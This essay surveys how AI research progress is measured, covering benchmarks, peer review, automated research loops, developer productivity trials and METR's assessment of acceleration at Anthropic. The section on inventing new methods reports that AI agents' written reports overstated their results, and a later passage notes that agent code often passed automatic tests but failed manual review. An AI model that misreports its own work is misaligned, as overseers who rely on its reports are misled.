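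Researchers can't tell from capability indices alone whether progress has sped up, because the trend depends on which models they include. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress on the Epoch index had roughly doubled since October 2025, but thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

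The acceleration of 2024 has better support, but it may be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found it in three measures: its own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so reinforcement learning works well. A fourth measure, based on an unusual programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it included only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Epoch also found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on its index, but by 40% in October 2024 on METR's measure. Either the data are too sparse to date the change precisely, or the two scales measure partly different abilities.

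Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the latest, from November, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than the company's best public model. Loss and capability can therefore improve together, but we can't tell from a single model how much of its higher score came from pretraining.

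## Measuring research itself: papers, ideas and automated research

Pretraining loss and capability indices measure models, so they can be used to judge a research idea only after someone has built a model with it. Conferences and funders have to judge research earlier, from a paper or even a proposal. AI companies also want to know how fast their own research is going. A good score for research itself would be particularly useful to small teams with unusual approaches that have ideas and early results but no competitive model.

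### Two committees for the same papers

Research is most commonly scored by its reviewers. To test how consistent these judgements are, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). This is closer to chance than it sounds, because both committees rejected most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The actual committees each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

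In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the papers. They estimated that half of the variation in the reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been better at recognising poor papers than good ones.

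Scores inevitably correlate less with later impact among accepted papers than among all submissions, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Suppose scores and later impact follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.4 across all submissions. Among the quarter with the highest scores, the correlation is only about 0.21. That would still be detectable in a few hundred papers, so the real scores probably contained less information than this. Citations are also a proxy, and they favour topics that many people work on, which puts research outside the current paradigm at a disadvantage whatever its quality.

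### Ideas before and after the experiments

Funders usually have to decide before there are any results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Si and colleagues compared 49 research ideas from people with 49 from a language model. The team made the writing style uniform, and experts rated the ideas without knowing who had written which. They rated the model's ideas as more novel and found no significant difference in feasibility. The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because it generated a large number of ideas to choose from, while each person contributed one.

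In a 2025 follow-up study, Si and colleagues tested whether these ratings would hold after the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the model. The researchers spent over 100 hours on average carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

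The experts had therefore overrated one source of ideas relative to the other, an error funders would especially want to avoid. But 43 projects is a small sample, and a hundred hours of work can't show what an idea would become after years of development.

Novelty ratings may also be nearly useless for predicting whether a method works. In MLRC-Bench, a benchmark built from seven research competitions, AI agents propose a method, implement it and try to improve on a baseline. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06 between the methods' novelty ratings and their measured effectiveness. They point out that this doesn't make the ratings wrong, because a method can be new and bad.

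### An index of disruption

Another approach is to look back at how a paper changed what later researchers cited. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people should cite it without citing the work it built on. The CD index turns this into a number:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 for a paper that consolidates earlier work to 1 for one that replaces it. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 12, the index is 4/20, or 0.2.

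Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and published the results in Nature in 2023. The average fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and many readers took this as evidence that science had become less innovative.

In 2024 Holst and colleagues found that the database was missing the reference lists of some papers. If the list were missing for the paper in the example, the calculation would find no papers that cite its references. Then b and c would be 0, all eight citing papers would count towards a, and the index would rise from 0.2 to its maximum of 1. Entries without references made up a larger share of the older papers, and Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to the fall in that share. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a substantial decline remains when they exclude these papers, so the size of the decline is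 in dispute.

Even with perfect data, the index would be hard to compare across decades. If authors list more references over time, b and c tend to grow, so the average index falls even if nobody's work has become less original. Citations also take years to accumulate, so a funder couldn't use the index to choose between current proposals.

### A loop that keeps whatever lowers the loss

One kind of machine learning research avoids these problems because a computer can score every step. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small program of this kind called autoresearch. It gives an AI agent the code that trains a small language model, and the agent works as follows:

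1. It reads the training code and the results so far.
2. It changes something, such as the learning rate or the design of the network.
3. It trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor.
4. It measures the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte.
5. It keeps the change if the loss fell, and otherwise restores the earlier code.
6. It starts again.

The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight, and no person has to judge whether an idea is interesting. The agent is not allowed to edit the code that computes the score, and because the score is measured in bits per byte, it can't gain by changing the tokenizer.

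Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model, and it found around 20 changes that lowered the loss. These also worked on a 24-layer model, though that model was only somewhat larger and had the same design. Together, the changes cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. The ranking of methods can change as models grow, so a loop of five-minute runs may also discard ideas that would have helped a large model.

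Luck can inflate the results of such a loop, just as it can inflate the top scores on a leaderboard. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and keeps each one that gives the lowest measured loss so far, it will keep about four on average. The log will then show a series of improvements that aren't real. Repeating each promising run would catch most of these false improvements, but leave time for fewer experiments per night.

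*FML-bench*, the comparison of research agents, has a related weakness. It describes the loop formally, with C_t for the code after step t and m_t for the change the agent makes:

C_t = C_t−1 ⊕ m_t

performance = the best test score among C₁, C₂, … C_T

The performance formula uses the same test data to choose the winner and to score it, so an agent that makes more attempts has more chances to get a high score by luck.

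The benchmark also measures how varied an agent's attempts are. It uses a neural network to convert each version of the code into a list of numbers, then calculates the average distance of these lists from their midpoint. In a version of the paper with eight tasks, agents that explored more widely did better. With 18 tasks, plain hill climbing was about as good as the best tree search. How agents should look for ideas can apparently depend on the choice of tasks.

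### Asking an agent to invent something

Adjusting existing code is different from inventing a new training method. Epoch AI tested the latter in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to come up with a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and measured how much of the human improvement they achieved:

share of the gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (human result − baseline)

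GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, an agent with 15% of the gain would have reached 51.5. The agents' written reports overstated their results, so someone who judged the work from the reports alone would have rated it too highly.

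This is a demanding standard, because the human method succeeded and many others that people try don't. One method is too little evidence to estimate how inventive the models are in general. The test also becomes outdated quickly. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. Nobody can tell how much of their improvement came from research ability. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch AI would need another good method that isn't in any model's training data.

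Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents two questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are again very few, and researchers may be especially critical of work on their own subject. The study still separates two abilities that Karpathy's loop combines, because the agents ran experiments competently but didn't produce findings that specialists would accept.

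### Which results a computer can check

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on whether anyone can verify what such agents produce. The most reliable check is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Next come program tests and laboratory experiments, then human judgement, and last a model's opinion. For example, developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

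The table combines this ranking with examples from Zhang and colleagues' survey.

| Research output | How evaluators check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant verifies each step | Whether the theorem is important |
| Scientific program | It has to run and pass tests | On one benchmark 92.2% of programs ran, but only 32.4% solved the task |
| Hypothesis drawn from data | Comparison with a published finding | A model scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without them |
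| Literature review | Ratings of content, or a quiz based on the text | One system got 4.42 out of 5 for content and 1.97 out of 10 on specific questions |
| Novelty of an idea | Comparison with earlier papers | One method agreed with experts on 81% of ideas, but the test had only 32 |
| Feasibility of an idea | Citations of papers related to each step | Whether the steps work together |

Most of these figures come from older models. Current models would score higher, but that wouldn't fix a faulty check. The hypothesis benchmark is supposed to test whether a system can discover something in data. If a model does almost as well without the data, much of its score must come from the wording of the question and general knowledge.

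The two ways of scoring literature reviews also rank systems differently. One system beat another on content, 4.42 to 4.20, but lost on the specific questions, 1.97 to 3.19. A developer who trained a system to maximise the content ratings would have favoured the review that was less useful for answering questions.

The number of attempts also causes confusion. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data science competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it succeeded at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been about 77% (1 − 0.831⁸). The successes must have been concentrated in the same competitions, so extra attempts helped much less than the average suggests. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts, reports the best of four separate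 eight-hour attempts as its result for 32 hours of human work. A person who worked on one problem for 32 hours might do better or worse.

Ding and colleagues also examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs that someone would need to reproduce a run. Likewise, only 38% reported any check that their results were new. In nine systems the agent ran the whole cycle from results back to new experiments, but in only one did an external check inside the cycle validate the results, and that system predates language model agents. (Ding and colleagues warn that two people who coded the same system agreed less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about published code.)

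Most evaluations in Zhang and colleagues' survey test whether a system gives correct results on a task that someone else has set. The researchers placed none in their higher category, which is for evaluations that would establish a real scientific contribution. It is even harder to check whether a research direction is worth years of work. Laboratories that automate research can therefore expect their clearest evidence of success on problems with a fast automatic score, and they may do more of that kind of research because they can see it working.

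### How fast developers think they are

Companies increasingly care about the speed of research as AI begins to help build its successors. The easiest way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the people who use it, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) let experienced open-source developers use AI tools on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

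The trial covered early 2025 tools and developers who knew their projects very well, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI today. The error in the self-reports is the more lasting result, because it shows that people can misjudge even whether the tools speed them up or slow them down. METR also found that an agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so counting completed tasks could also be misleading.

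METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February METR (2026) called the trial's data an unreliable signal. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who signed up, and some measurements of working time were unreliable.

For example, suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, one would take one hour and the other three and a half. If the developer keeps the first task out of the trial to avoid having to do it without AI, the trial finds a saving of 12.5%, while the saving across both tasks is 44%. METR (2026) therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data estimate. Randomised trials are the best way to measure the effect of a tool, but they become harder to run as the tool becomes more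 useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

### Counting code and hours

Anthropic has published figures on merged code, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code merged per contributor per day was about eight times the 2021–2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

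Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa considered puts the increase in a researcher's output at more than twofold. Others at METR disagree. A simple formula shows why the assumptions matter:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is the importance of code, and the amount of other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times as much research if s is 0.5, but only 1.5 times as much if s is 0.2. If agents write longer code for the same purpose, eightfold is also too high an estimate of the increase in useful code.

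People may also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but if one chart was enough, the research has gained nothing. In a survey from May, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. Value is closer to what matters for research, but METR admits it is harder for respondents to estimate.

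Faster staff don't speed up a laboratory's progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computing time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone's labour became four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.75. The essay describes the fourfold figure as very unlikely.

Staff estimates have since risen sharply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May for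 its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed measures that other laboratories could also publish (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). They cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that outside evaluators should monitor these figures from within the company. These figures would make it much easier to see how research is changing, but none of them directly measures its speed. If agents took on half of the experiments and worked at the same pace as people, AI's share of the research would rise but the pace of progress would stay the same.

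### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure how fast a laboratory is progressing. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main evidence in the public report is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

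The estimates vary considerably with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports most of the figures in the table.

| Method | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
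| The same scores with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress in the past year, and at 2.9 times, nearly three years. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

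dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump on its own, without any change in pace. The distinction matters for forecasts, since a jump from a larger model doesn't imply that the next year will also be faster.

METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be at about 1.2 without AI's help. METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that didn't use AI, so the 80% depends on judgement far more than the benchmark trend does. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role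 in late 2025.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention METR's caution that messier work may have sped up less. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where the gap Naam found between benchmark time horizons and real research tasks widened between June and October. However, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and wasn't confident in this.

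Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the complete evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions prevent the kind of open sharing of data and code that Donoho credited for the field's progress.

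Small differences in these estimates can have practical consequences. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators, but the confidence interval on the main index, 1.5 to 2.8, was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
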